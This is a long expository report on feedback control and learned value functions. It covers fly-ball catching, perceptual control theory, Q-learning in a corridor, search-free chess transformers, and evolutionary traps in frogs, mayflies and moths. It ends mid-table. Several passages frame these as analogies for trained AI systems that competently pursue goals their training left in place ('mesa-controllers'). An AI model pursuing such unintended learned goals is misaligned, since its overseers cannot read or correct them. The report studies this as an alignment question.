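An outfielder in baseball has to reach the place where a ball will land. The fielder could estimate the ball's speed and direction, predict its path and run to the end of it. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that, if air resistance is ignored, there is a simpler way.

If the ball leaves the bat at ground level with forward and upward speeds of 20 metres per second each, and gravity is 10 metres per second squared, it lands after four seconds, 80 metres away. The table shows the tangent of the angle at which a motionless fielder has to look up to see it.

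| Fielder stands at | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (too close) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 80 m (where it lands) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90 m (too far back) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate. If the rate increases, the fielder should run back, and if it decreases, the fielder should run forward. A fielder who keeps the rate constant reaches the landing point without working out where it is. In 1993, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders and found that they ran so that the tangent's acceleration stayed close to zero, rather than running to the landing point and waiting there.

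Other researchers have proposed different controlled variables, such as the apparent straightness of the ball's path. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* cites fly-ball models among those that closely reproduce human behaviour by controlling a perception. As with tracking, a match between the model's running path and the fielder's supports the rule but doesn't exclude the possibility that the fielder also predicts. The rule does show that a task that seems to require prediction can be done without it.

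### Machines built on the theory

In 2021, Joseph Barter and Henry Yin built a four-legged robot from a hierarchy of simple feedback loops. It kept its posture and walked over uneven ground with no training and no internal model of its body or surroundings. *An analog robot that resembles the human mind* cites the robot as evidence that closed-loop control can generate robust behaviour in machines.

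*PCT vs. FEP* (2025) gives more detailed numbers from a much simpler simulation, a reimplementation of a model bacterium that Marken and Powers designed. The bacterium's perceptual signal depends on how directly it is swimming toward a food source. Error accumulates while the signal is below its reference, and when the total reaches a threshold the bacterium tumbles into a random new direction. Of 2,880 variants with different settings, 96% reached the food within 5,000 time steps. The researchers chose the range of settings and kept the start and the food in fixed places, so the figure mainly shows that the design isn't fragile.

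Adding more levels is harder. In a LessWrong discussion of Powers's book, a commenter compared the hierarchy to the layered robots Rodney Brooks built around 1990, which worked up from simple animal-like behaviour. The commenter said that successive layers became quite difficult to implement. Powers's theory specifies what a higher loop should do, but an engineer still has to find the right perceptions for it.

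### Delays and movements that can't be corrected

Feedback in any living body arrives late. Suppose the heater's readings reach the controller three steps late, and the device can also cool. With k = 0.5, the room climbs from 10 degrees to 32.5, falls back to 5, and keeps swinging, more widely each time. With k cut to 0.1, it settles at 20, but after nine steps it is still 2.5 degrees short. The controller without a delay was within a fiftieth of a degree by then.

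When people track an unpredictable target, they lag about 0.2 seconds behind it, but they hardly lag at all behind one that repeats a smooth pattern. Many researchers take this as evidence that the brain predicts the target with a model. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (Parker, Weightman and colleagues, 2020) suggests a simpler explanation, that people perceive a moving target as further along than it is, in proportion to its speed. If a target moves at 10 cm per second and the delay is 0.2 seconds, a shift of 2 cm cancels the lag. This is a crude prediction, but it doesn't require comparing alternatives, so a controller could make it without search.

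People and monkeys also track in bursts rather than smoothly. *Evidence for an Error Deadzone in Compensatory Tracking* (Wolpert, Miall and colleagues, 1992) describes two explanations. Either they pause after each movement, or they have a deadzone, a range of small errors that trigger no correction. A deadzone fits the theory easily, since many thermostats have one. Pauses fit less well, because the hand would run without feedback during them. *PCT vs. FEP* accepts that limb control may partly work without feedback.

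Some actions leave no time for correction. One objection in a debate between Hans Blom and Powers, printed in *Closed Loop* (1993), was that stabilizing control doesn't suit top performance. A high jumper, for example, cares only about the highest point of the jump. Flying a rocket to Mars at full power involves one decision, when to turn round, and people usually have to find the right moment by trial and error.

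The height of the jump is known only when it is too late to change, so no feedback loop can correct it within the attempt, although a defender could answer that the jumper still controls stride and posture during the run-up. The jumper can improve the height from one attempt to the next, which makes this a case for selection.

### Where references come from, and how loops change

Each loop gets its reference from the one above. To explain what sets the references at the top, Powers proposed that the organism has built-in references for essential variables such as body temperature, and that the rest of the hierarchy develops to serve them. When an essential variable drifts from its reference, the properties of the control loops begin to change at random, and the changes stop when the error shrinks. He called this reorganization. It resembles Ashby's homeostat, which rewired itself at random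 until it became stable.

So the theory does include a selection process, but it changes the controller instead of comparing the controller's actions. A trained system is therefore in the same position as an animal. Its references are whatever the process that shaped its control loops happened to leave in place, so they need not be anything a designer wrote down.

As an account of learning, reorganization looks weak. Random changes work for the model bacterium because it has only one direction to get right. In a network with a million parameters, a small step in a random direction typically gives less than a thousandth of the improvement of an equal step in the best direction. Gradient descent computes the best direction, so unlike random change, it scales to large networks. The evidence is also limited. By 2020, researchers had published 13 peer-reviewed studies or book chapters that simulated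 tracking with the theory's model, with 53 participants in total, and none of them modelled reorganization.

### How researchers regard the theory now

Perceptual control theory has a small, loyal following. In the foreword to *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), Marken complained that people had misunderstood and ignored Powers but had rarely disagreed with him. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) found only a handful of people still working in the tradition. The reviewer had read the book after being impressed by how well the theory fitted the experience of driving.

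Some neuroscientists have adopted perceptual control theory wholeheartedly. In Brain Inspired's *BI 119 Henry Yin* (2021), Yin argues that neuroscience is in crisis because it treats the brain as a device that turns inputs into outputs, and he proposes a hierarchy of control loops instead. More conventional control theory also has limited use in behavioural and cognitive neuroscience, according to NYU Shanghai's *How Control Theory Sheds Light on the Brain's Visual-Motor Abilities* (2025), which announced a review by the neuroscientist Li Li.

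Perceptual control theory's nearest competitor is Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that organisms act to reduce the gap between what they expect to sense and what they do sense. Slate Star Codex's *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (2019) argued that the two theories are fundamentally the same. *PCT vs. FEP* argues that they differ philosophically, because a control loop needs no internal model of the world, while the free energy approach describes organisms as if they had one.

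The 2025 comparison maps a free energy agent's structure onto a control-theory agent's and argues that perceptual control theory can formally count as a subset of the free energy framework. In the bacterium simulation, the two models did about equally well (96% against 96.1%), although the control model was simpler. But the researchers had picked the ranges of settings to make those percentages match. They also left out currents and shifting chemical concentrations, the conditions most likely to favor an organism that estimates its uncertainty.

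## Acting greedily on a learned value function

REACTOR gets stuck when an obstacle forces a detour, because its rule only moves it closer to the lamp. Reinforcement learning can get an agent around the obstacle without planning. The agent learns a value for each position that reflects how many steps away the reward is, including any detour, and then always moves to the neighboring position with the highest value.

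### Q-learning and the Bellman equation

Christopher Watkins introduced the best-known method of this kind, Q-learning, in a 1989 doctoral thesis. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. It stands for the return the agent can expect if it takes a now and the best available action at every later step. The correct values satisfy an equation that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

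Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. (If chance affects what happens next, the right-hand side becomes an average.) The agent learns with the update rule from the first section, applied to actions and with this maximum added:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Because of the maximum, the estimates come to describe the best behaviour even if the agent has only acted at random. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that they converge on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, stores each estimate separately in a table, and shrinks its step sizes suitably. Few interesting problems are small enough to meet these conditions. In practice a neural network usually replaces the table, and the guarantee no longer holds.

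### A corridor with five states

A corridor has five states, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent can step left or right, but a step left from state 1 leaves it where it is. Entering state 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A step right from state 4 is worth 1. State 3 is one step further away, so it is worth 0.9, and states 2 and 1 are worth 0.81 and 0.729. In state 3, stepping right leads to a state worth 1 and scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while stepping left leads to a state worth 0.81 and scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The whole table looks like this:

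| State | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

Suppose the table starts full of zeros, the step size is 1 and the agent happens to walk straight down the corridor every time. The first run changes only the score for stepping right from state 4. The second run gives state 3 its 0.9, and the fourth gives state 1 its value.

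An agent acts greedily if it always takes the action with the highest score. In this corridor the greedy agent steps right from every state. At each step it compares two stored numbers, without representing a route or considering anything beyond its next move. It still walks directly to the reward, and if someone moves it back to state 1, it does so again. With 100 states instead of five, the values at the left end would be about 0.00003, but right would still score higher than left in every state, and the agent would walk all 99 steps. It can do this without looking ahead because training has already carried the reward's effect back to the values at the start.

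Without discounting (a discount factor of 1), every entry in the table would be 1, because the agent could always step left now and collect the reward later. It would then have no reason to prefer either direction.

### Is choosing the highest score a search?

On a literal reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the greedy agent is an optimizer, because it scores candidates and picks the best. It also fits Demski's description of selection, since looking up one candidate's score doesn't affect another's. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) say that a network that evaluates every legal move and plays the best one is "emulating a search of depth 1".

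But the scores are stored estimates. SEARCHER simulates each plan and scores what happens, while the greedy agent doesn't compute any consequences. It doesn't even need to compare scores. Someone could record the highest-scoring action for each state in the table and delete the scores, and the resulting policy, "right, right, right, right", would behave identically. And if picking the largest of several outputs were enough to make a system an optimizer, an image classifier that picks the most likely of a thousand labels would be one too, which can't be what the definition was meant to cover.

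An agent that stores a value for each state instead of each action falls in between. To compare actions, it has to predict which state each one would lead to, so it needs a model of the world that reaches one step ahead. In the corridor it makes the same moves as the agent that stores action values, which doesn't simulate anything.

An agent's behaviour depends on where its scores come from, and whether we call the process "search" probably matters little. SEARCHER can discover a good plan that training never rewarded, as long as its simulation is accurate. The greedy agent's choices can't be better than its stored estimates, so it is reasonable to treat it as a controller even though it makes a small comparison at each step.

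### Where the goal is

A programmer can change SEARCHER's goal without changing its knowledge of the grid, because they are separate parts of the program. The greedy agent has only the eight numbers in the table, each of which combines the location of the reward, the layout of the corridor, the discount factor and an assumption about how the agent will behave later.

Someone who knows the corridor's layout and the discount factor can recover the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation into r = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′). A step right from state 3 gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and a step right from state 4 gives 1, so the goal is the right-hand end. But neither the layout nor the discount factor is in the table. Someone who wrongly believed the two controls were swapped would get 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.171 for "right" in state 3. Someone who believed the discount factor was zero would conclude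 that the scores were the rewards, and that the agent was collecting a small reward at every step rather than trying to reach the far end.

All of these readings fit the table perfectly, so the table alone doesn't determine a goal. The agent is also hard to retarget, because doing so would require changing most of the numbers together.

### Moving the reward

Now suppose that the reward moves to the left end. Entering state 1 pays 1 and ends the run, and entering state 5 still ends the run but pays nothing. An agent with the old table, a step size of 0.5 and no random exploration starts each run in state 3:

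| Run | What the agent does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks to the right end and gets nothing | 2 |
| 2 | wanders between states 2, 3 and 4, then reaches the left end | 18 |
| 3 | tries state 4 once more, then goes left | 4 |
| 4 | goes straight to the left end | 2 |

In the second run, the agent keeps returning to whichever state still has a high score from before, and each visit lowers that score a little. A planner needs only one edit to its objective to reflect the change, and then it goes left on its first step. The Q-learner can't be edited this way, because no entry in its table represents the location of the reward.

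If the agent could see where the reward was and had trained with it at either end, a larger table could hold a separate set of scores for each case. The agent would then turn round at once when the reward moved. Fast adaptation therefore shows planning only if training didn't cover the change.

### Habits in rats

Psychologists have used a similar test on animals since the early 1980s. Anthony Dickinson, working first with Christopher Adams and later with Bernard Balleine, argued that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on what the animal knows about the action's outcome and how much it currently values that outcome. An action that a stimulus triggers regardless of the outcome's current value is a habit.

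The standard experiment has three stages. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it eats to make it ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can only use what it already knows. If it received the food, it could learn during the test that pressing had become a bad idea, as the agent did in the corridor.

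Rats with moderate training press much less after the food has lost its value, but Adams reported in 1982 that this changes with more training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had kept its value.

Brain lesions can separate the two patterns. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still respond to the loss of value even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, behave habitually after only moderate training.

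In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan connected this to reinforcement learning. On their account, habits use stored values like those in Q-learning, goal-directed actions use a model of what leads to what, and the brain relies on whichever is currently less uncertain. Stored values need a lot of experience to become accurate, so they take over as training goes on.

Dickinson's criterion is much stricter than the cybernetic ones. REACTOR meets the cybernetic criteria, but by Dickinson's it has only a habit, because it would go to the lamp just as reliably after the lamp had become worthless. Similarly, an overtrained rat can reach the lever from anywhere in the cage and will press it competently for food it would refuse to eat. Meeting the cybernetic criteria but failing Dickinson's is a bad combination for safety, and reporting both results seems more informative than arguing over which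 criterion defines goal-directedness.

A system can also pass Dickinson's test without planning. In 1993 Dayan proposed a learner, now known as the successor representation, that stores how often and how soon each state tends to follow an action, and separately stores the reward in each state. If the reward in one state changes, the learner can compute the new scores at once by multiplication and addition. However, its predictions assume its old behaviour. An agent that had always walked to the right along the corridor would notice a new reward at the left end only from state 2, the state beside it.

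### Habits in people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce human habits in the laboratory. In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty had volunteers press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, volunteers with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

Others could not reproduce the effect. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to an outcome's value. A joint study by four laboratories, published in 2022, found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed the participants were.

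Time pressure has worked better at revealing habits. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained people for several days to press a particular key for each symbol, then changed some of the keys. Given enough time, people pressed the new key, but with only a fraction of a second they often pressed the old one. Perhaps habits formed in the other experiments too, and people had time to override them. A few days of key pressing is also very little practice compared with what everyday habits get.

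The two systems may be less separate than this division suggests. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, found that human choices fit cooperation between the systems better than competition. In the cooperative account, stored values control behaviour while the model-based system retrains them by replaying and simulating experience. A person could then adapt to a change without planning at the moment of choice, because the planning happened earlier. This makes habits harder to recognize from outside, as it would in an AI system that updated its stored values between tasks.

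### How much lookahead ordinary tasks need

Given these limits of acting greedily on stored values, how often does a task require more? In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. The largest had tens of millions of states.

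They then considered an agent that picks every action at random. In about two-thirds of the environments, taking the action with the highest value for this random agent was optimal. In the corridor, for example, states 1 to 4 have values of about 0.27, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.71 under a random walker. These are much lower than the optimal values but still rise toward the reward, so acting greedily on them leads straight to it. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves that, in a five-state corridor like this one, the random walker's values never increase with distance from the goal.

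The property also went together with success in training. Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO, a popular model-free algorithm, for up to five million steps in each environment:

| Is acting greedily on the random agent's values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

Acting greedily on a random policy's values can fail even in a simple environment. Suppose one door gives a reward of 0.3 immediately, and another leads to a three-step bridge with a reward of 1 on the far side. Each step has one safe button and one that makes the agent fall. A random agent crosses one time in eight, so its value for the bridge is 0.125, and the greedy choice is the first door. An algorithm that tries every sequence of three moves before switching to random play would choose the bridge. Its best sequence goes through the second door and takes two safe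 steps, which leaves a one-in-two chance of crossing and a value of 0.5.

The effective horizon measures this. If an algorithm has to try all sequences of k moves and then run m random continuations from the end of each, the effective horizon is k + log m, where the base of the logarithm is the number of available actions. The amount of experience needed grows exponentially with the effective horizon rather than with the length of the task. Laidlaw and colleagues' simple algorithm, which works this way, needed less experience than deep Q-learning in more than half of the environments.

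These sequences are tried out in the environment itself during training, so the finished policy doesn't have to look ahead. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extended the analysis to environments with chance events and to neural networks.

A commenter on *On Goal-Models* found the result unsurprising. Most algorithms start with random behaviour, so they first learn the values of a random agent, and training is bound to be easy on tasks where those values already favour the right actions. The commenter expected the pattern to disappear with a different way of exploring. This seems a plausible explanation of why PPO succeeds, but the two-thirds count comes from exact calculation and doesn't depend on any training algorithm. The count still depends on which benchmarks are used, and researchers may have chosen these partly because their algorithms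 could make progress on them.

### Chess without explicit search

Chess should be much harder for a greedy agent, since the consequences of a move can depend on a single reply many moves later. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play from learned evaluations alone. They took ten million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the winning chances after every legal move. Producing the 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of computing time on a single machine. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict these estimates.

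To play, the network scores each legal move and the program makes the move with the highest score. Unlike in Q-learning, the network learned these values from Stockfish rather than from its own experience, but the choice works as it does in the corridor. Memorization can't explain the results, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The largest network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training.

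Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two pools of players have different scales, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament, which gave these ratings:

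| Engine | Choosing by value, no explicit search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270M transformer | 2299 | not applicable |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move scored | not applicable | 2711 |

The transformer had trouble finishing games that it had nearly won. Training gave every forced win the same score of 100%, so a checkmate in three moves looked no better than one in five. The program could alternate between two winning plans without finishing either, and sometimes it drew or lost. The same problem occurs in the corridor example without a discount. Ruoss and colleagues fixed it by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed that the position was winning, so the rated player had a little help from search.

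Later networks are stronger than DeepMind's. On a scale that fixes DeepMind's network at 2299, Monroe and Chalmers's 2024 network reached 2385, and the network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reached 2466. The 2026 network scored 2374 when it made a single pass over the board and played the move it rated most probable. Evaluating the position after each legal move therefore added about 90 points, a rough measure of how much a depth-one search contributes.

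None of these numbers is an ordinary rating. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer to call such networks "master" rather than "grandmaster", because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls. *CHSM8* (2026) rated DeepMind's three networks only by their results against Stockfish, and got ratings between 2403 and 2584. The 136-million-parameter network was rated higher than the largest one.

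Miłosz and colleagues also tried to move beyond imitation. They point out that a network trained to copy a search learns moves that suit a player who can search, in positions that such a player would reach. Further training by self-play without search raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% but improved playing strength only slightly, if at all. A version trained only on puzzles solved more of them but lost about 260 rating points. A longer run might still do better. Researchers have also found signs that Leela's network looks ahead internally, so it may be searching even when it plays without explicit search.

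Adding search still makes a large difference. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network that rates 1,658 when it plays its preferred move directly and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrink as the search grows, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

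## Animal traps and supernormal stimuli

The overtrained rat kept pressing its lever after an experimenter spoiled the food because its habit had not changed. People do something similar to wild animals when they change the surroundings faster than the animals can adapt. *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps* (Zimmer, 2013) describes a Cuban tree frog that swallowed a Christmas light in a Florida garden. For thousands of years the only small glowing things on trees were insects, so frogs that snapped at a glow got a meal. Frogs still do this even though a glow is no longer a reliable sign of food.

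Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. Selection favoured a response to a cue that signalled some benefit, but the environment changed and the cue no longer signals it. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman defined the term in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002). In that paper, an ecological trap is the special case in which an animal chooses a bad habitat. According to Robertson and Blumstein's *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (2019), demonstrating a trap requires showing that animals like the bad option at least as much as the alternatives, and that those that take it survive or reproduce less well. If they prefer the bad option, the trap is severe. The frog is a doubtful case, since frogs seldom swallow lights and this one eventually spat it out.

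A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object does. Such a stimulus can make a trap much worse, but it isn't always a trap itself. For example, a chick loses very little by pecking at a painted stick.

### Herring gull chicks

A young herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill to get food. Niko Tinbergen tested this in the 1940s by showing chicks model heads with patches of different colours and positions. In 1950 he and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip than at a parent's bill. They suggested that the rod resembles the bill as a crouching hatchling first sees it. Later experiments found little support for this explanation, but some evidence that the rod shares features with the food chicks prefer.

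*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated the patch experiments. With Tinbergen's procedure, black patches attracted more pecks than red ones, as he had also found, but he had not shown each colour equally often. When the Dutch team did, the chicks tended to prefer red, as he had believed all along. His later accounts had gradually left out this complication. In a news story quoted on Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, ten Cate said that each change was small, but together they made the result look simpler and clearer than it had been.

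So the conclusion held up, on better evidence than Tinbergen had. Delius and Thompson found in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* that the preference varies with brightness, so even "chicks prefer red" is a simplification.

### Beetles on bottles and mayflies on roads

Male Australian jewel beetles fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts that the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with a beer bottle in Western Australia in September 1981. They laid four bottles on open ground, and two of these attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted bottles in all. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their report that the beetles never left unless the researchers removed them. One male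 stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

Males recognize females by size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture, and the bottles had bumps around the base. Observations of six males on four bottles are not enough to establish which feature mattered. The manufacturer later removed the bumps and, according to Robertson and Blumstein, the males went back to females, which is more informative evidence.

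The mayfly evidence is much stronger. Mayflies mate over streams and lay their eggs on the water, but near Budapest they also mated over a dry asphalt road and laid their eggs on it. A female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all of them die on the asphalt. For *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads* (1998), Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square in 30 seconds. The table gives the total count for each evening.

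| Species and date | Shiny black plastic | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 23 May 1996 | 530 | shiny white plastic 10, aluminium foil 4 |
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 17 June 1996 | 217 | slightly shiny black cloth 38, matt white cloth 3 |
| *Epeorus silvicola*, 6 May 1997 | 241 | matt black cloth 1, matt white cloth 0 |

Mayflies find water by its polarized light: the surface of a stream reflects light whose waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal direction. A surface that is both dark and smooth does the same, but neither shininess nor blackness is enough by itself. The slightly shiny cloth polarized light weakly and attracted a few mayflies.

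Asphalt can be a supernormal stimulus. Natural water polarizes roughly 30% to 80% of the light it reflects, while asphalt, glass and solar panels can exceed 95%. In *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018) set out oil-filled trays beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. The trays polarized about 16%, 28%, 51%, 87% and 99% of the reflected light and caught 6,720 water-breeding flies. In all seven families with enough flies to analyse, the catch generally rose with polarization, well past the natural range, although in two families it dropped at the highest level.

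One would expect this from a rule such as "the more polarized, the better". The rule worked as long as nothing on land exceeded 80% polarization, and under those conditions selection could not act against a preference for 99%.

### Why insects circle lamps

Insects at lamps are the first case so far with a working model of what happens inside the animal, and that model is a feedback loop.

Most flying insects keep their backs toward the brightest part of what they see, a reflex called the dorsal light response. The sky has been the brightest part, even at night, for as long as insects have flown, so the reflex keeps them upright. Small insects especially need it because they can't glide, and most of their other senses detect how fast they are rotating rather than which way is up.

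In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) studied what this reflex does near a lamp. They made 477 recordings, mostly of moths and butterflies, with paired high-speed cameras in Costa Rica. Near a lamp, the insects did three things they hardly ever did in the dark. Some orbited the lamp, some climbed steeply while facing away from it until they stalled, and those that flew directly above it turned upside down and dived into the ground.

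In the laboratory, the team glued reflective markers to dragonflies and moths and tracked their movements. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted toward it, and seldom flew toward it. On a scale from −1 (back tilted directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly toward it), the four kinds of insect averaged between 0.79 and 0.84, while common darter dragonflies in darkness averaged 0.17. Yellow underwing moths banked at a median of 48 degrees near a lamp, compared with about 14 degrees under a diffuse ceiling light.

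Leaning leads to circling because an insect's wings push roughly in the direction of its back, so an insect that leans also accelerates sideways. Suppose a moth flies level at 2 metres per second, with a lamp 40 cm above it and 40 cm to its left. If its back points at the lamp, it banks at 45 degrees. If its wings still support its weight, its sideways acceleration equals gravity, and it turns in a circle with a radius of about 2² / 9.8 = 0.41 metres. This circle goes round the lamp, so the moth's back keeps pointing at the lamp and the turn continues.

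Fabian and colleagues simulated this with the same kind of proportional control as the heater's. The simulated insect made three corrections. One rotated its back toward the light, another rotated its back toward true vertical, and the third kept its body in line with the direction of flight. In the worked examples, the correction toward the light was 15 times as strong as the correction toward vertical, so an error of 10 degrees produced a rotation of 150 degrees per second toward the light. The same settings gave orbits, stalls or dives, depending only on where the insect started. In 300 further runs with random settings, the insects' distance from the lamp hardly changed (a median of −0.06 metres per second). Without the correction toward the light, they flew away at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

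An old rival theory holds that insects navigate by keeping the moon at a constant angle and mistake the lamp for it. An insect doing this should keep the lamp on the same side of its body. The team hung up two lamps and switched from one to the other while an insect was orbiting. In 37 of 70 videos the insect began to orbit the new lamp, and in 25 of those 37 it also reversed direction, which put the new lamp on the other side of its body. These reversals are strong evidence against the theory.

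Insects flipped over and crashed when an ultraviolet bulb shone down on a white sheet on the ground, but they flew normally when the bulb lit a sheet stretched above them. Their paths under the raised sheet were 1.21 times the straight-line distance, compared with 3.21 times near a bare lamp.

The heater with the biased sensor had a faulty part that a technician could replace. The insect, by contrast, has eyes that correctly locate the brightest light and muscles that respond correctly. It goes wrong because the brightest light no longer reliably indicates which way is up, and that connection was always a feature of the environment.

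The case also shows how easily an observer can mistake a side effect for a goal. The insects hold steady the angle between their backs and the light, and gathering at the lamp is a side effect. Under the overhead sheet, they still keep their backs to the light, but they fly off. Several definitions from earlier in this report would nevertheless count the lamp as their target, because insects gather there, stay, and often move to another lamp when the first goes out.

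Some things remain unexplained. Vinegar flies and three oleander hawkmoths flew over the lamps undisturbed, although lamps in the field do trap hawkmoths. Fabian and colleagues also don't know why insects don't lean toward the moon. Their cameras covered only a few metres, so the reflex may not explain how insects arrive from far away. In an earlier study they cite, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended up at the lamp.

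### More attractive, more harmful, or both

In *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013) offer a general account in which traps arise when a cue becomes more attractive, the outcome of following it becomes worse, or both.

Some beetles lay their eggs in fallen trees. Freshly cut timber gives them the usual cues, but their offspring now die at the sawmill, so only the outcome has changed. A more attractive cue can also mislead, as when songbirds prefer large nest boxes but raise fewer young in them. Asphalt changes both the cue and the outcome for insects that find water by its polarized light, since it can polarize light more strongly than water does and no eggs laid on it survive.

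Zimmer reports that the three biologists surveyed 445 studies and found that 86% of severe traps combined danger with heightened attraction. This follows partly from the definition, since a trap is severe only if animals prefer it to better habitat. If a place gets worse but looks the same as the good places, animals will choose it about as often as before, so the trap isn't severe. An exaggerated cue is an obvious way to create a preference. The other way is for the best habitat to turn bad while still looking best, as happens where poachers hunt Andean bears in the richest forest.

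The framework also predicts that a new object will be a more dangerous trap the more closely it resembles a cue that was reliable in the past, especially if ignoring that cue had severe consequences. A mayfly that rejects water loses all its offspring, so it cannot be very cautious in responding to polarized light, its cue for water.

### How often populations escape

There is little evidence on escape from traps. Researchers usually have only short-term estimates of how much a trap harms the animals in it, and much of the argument that traps cause populations to collapse rests on simulations. In one simulation, from *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015), traps do the most damage when they make up much of the habitat, greatly reduce survival or reproduction, and are highly attractive.

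Robertson and Blumstein found 43 papers that clearly demonstrated traps in a total of 100 species with a recorded conservation status. About 53% of these species are threatened, compared with 12% of birds, 20% of mammals and 41% of amphibians. Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that this may only show that biologists prefer to study rare animals. Traps are known to have wiped out one butterfly population and one of the last two populations of a fringe-fingered lizard.

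In the clearest cases of escape, people removed the trap. The brewery changed its bottles, and a white grid on solar panels stops aquatic insects from laying eggs on them.

Learning does not always free an animal from an evolutionary trap, and *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains why. Some mistakes kill the animal, and others involve a choice it makes only once. Sometimes the result comes too late to learn from, as when a frog lays its eggs in a pond that dries up after the frog has left. A bad choice can also bring an immediate reward. Gannets that follow fishing boats get an easy meal, but the scraps are poor food for their chicks.

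Evolution can also free a population from a trap, if it has time. *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an evolutionary experiment, suggests that a trap can be very stable when animals inherit their habitat preference. If animals instead come to prefer the kind of place where they grew up, a few will settle in the better habitat by mistake, and their offspring will choose it.

### Do trapped animals really not search?

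Each step in the argument from these animals to mesa-controllers needs checking, starting with the claim that the animals don't plan. The argument is that an optimization process gave them wrong goals, which they pursue competently without planning, so trained systems could do the same.

A story about the digger wasp *Sphex* is often cited as proof that insects are simple machines, but Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to its sources and found that the experimental results had been mixed from the beginning. In the story, which Dennett retold for 30 years, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, supposedly without end.

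| Researcher | Result |
|---|---|
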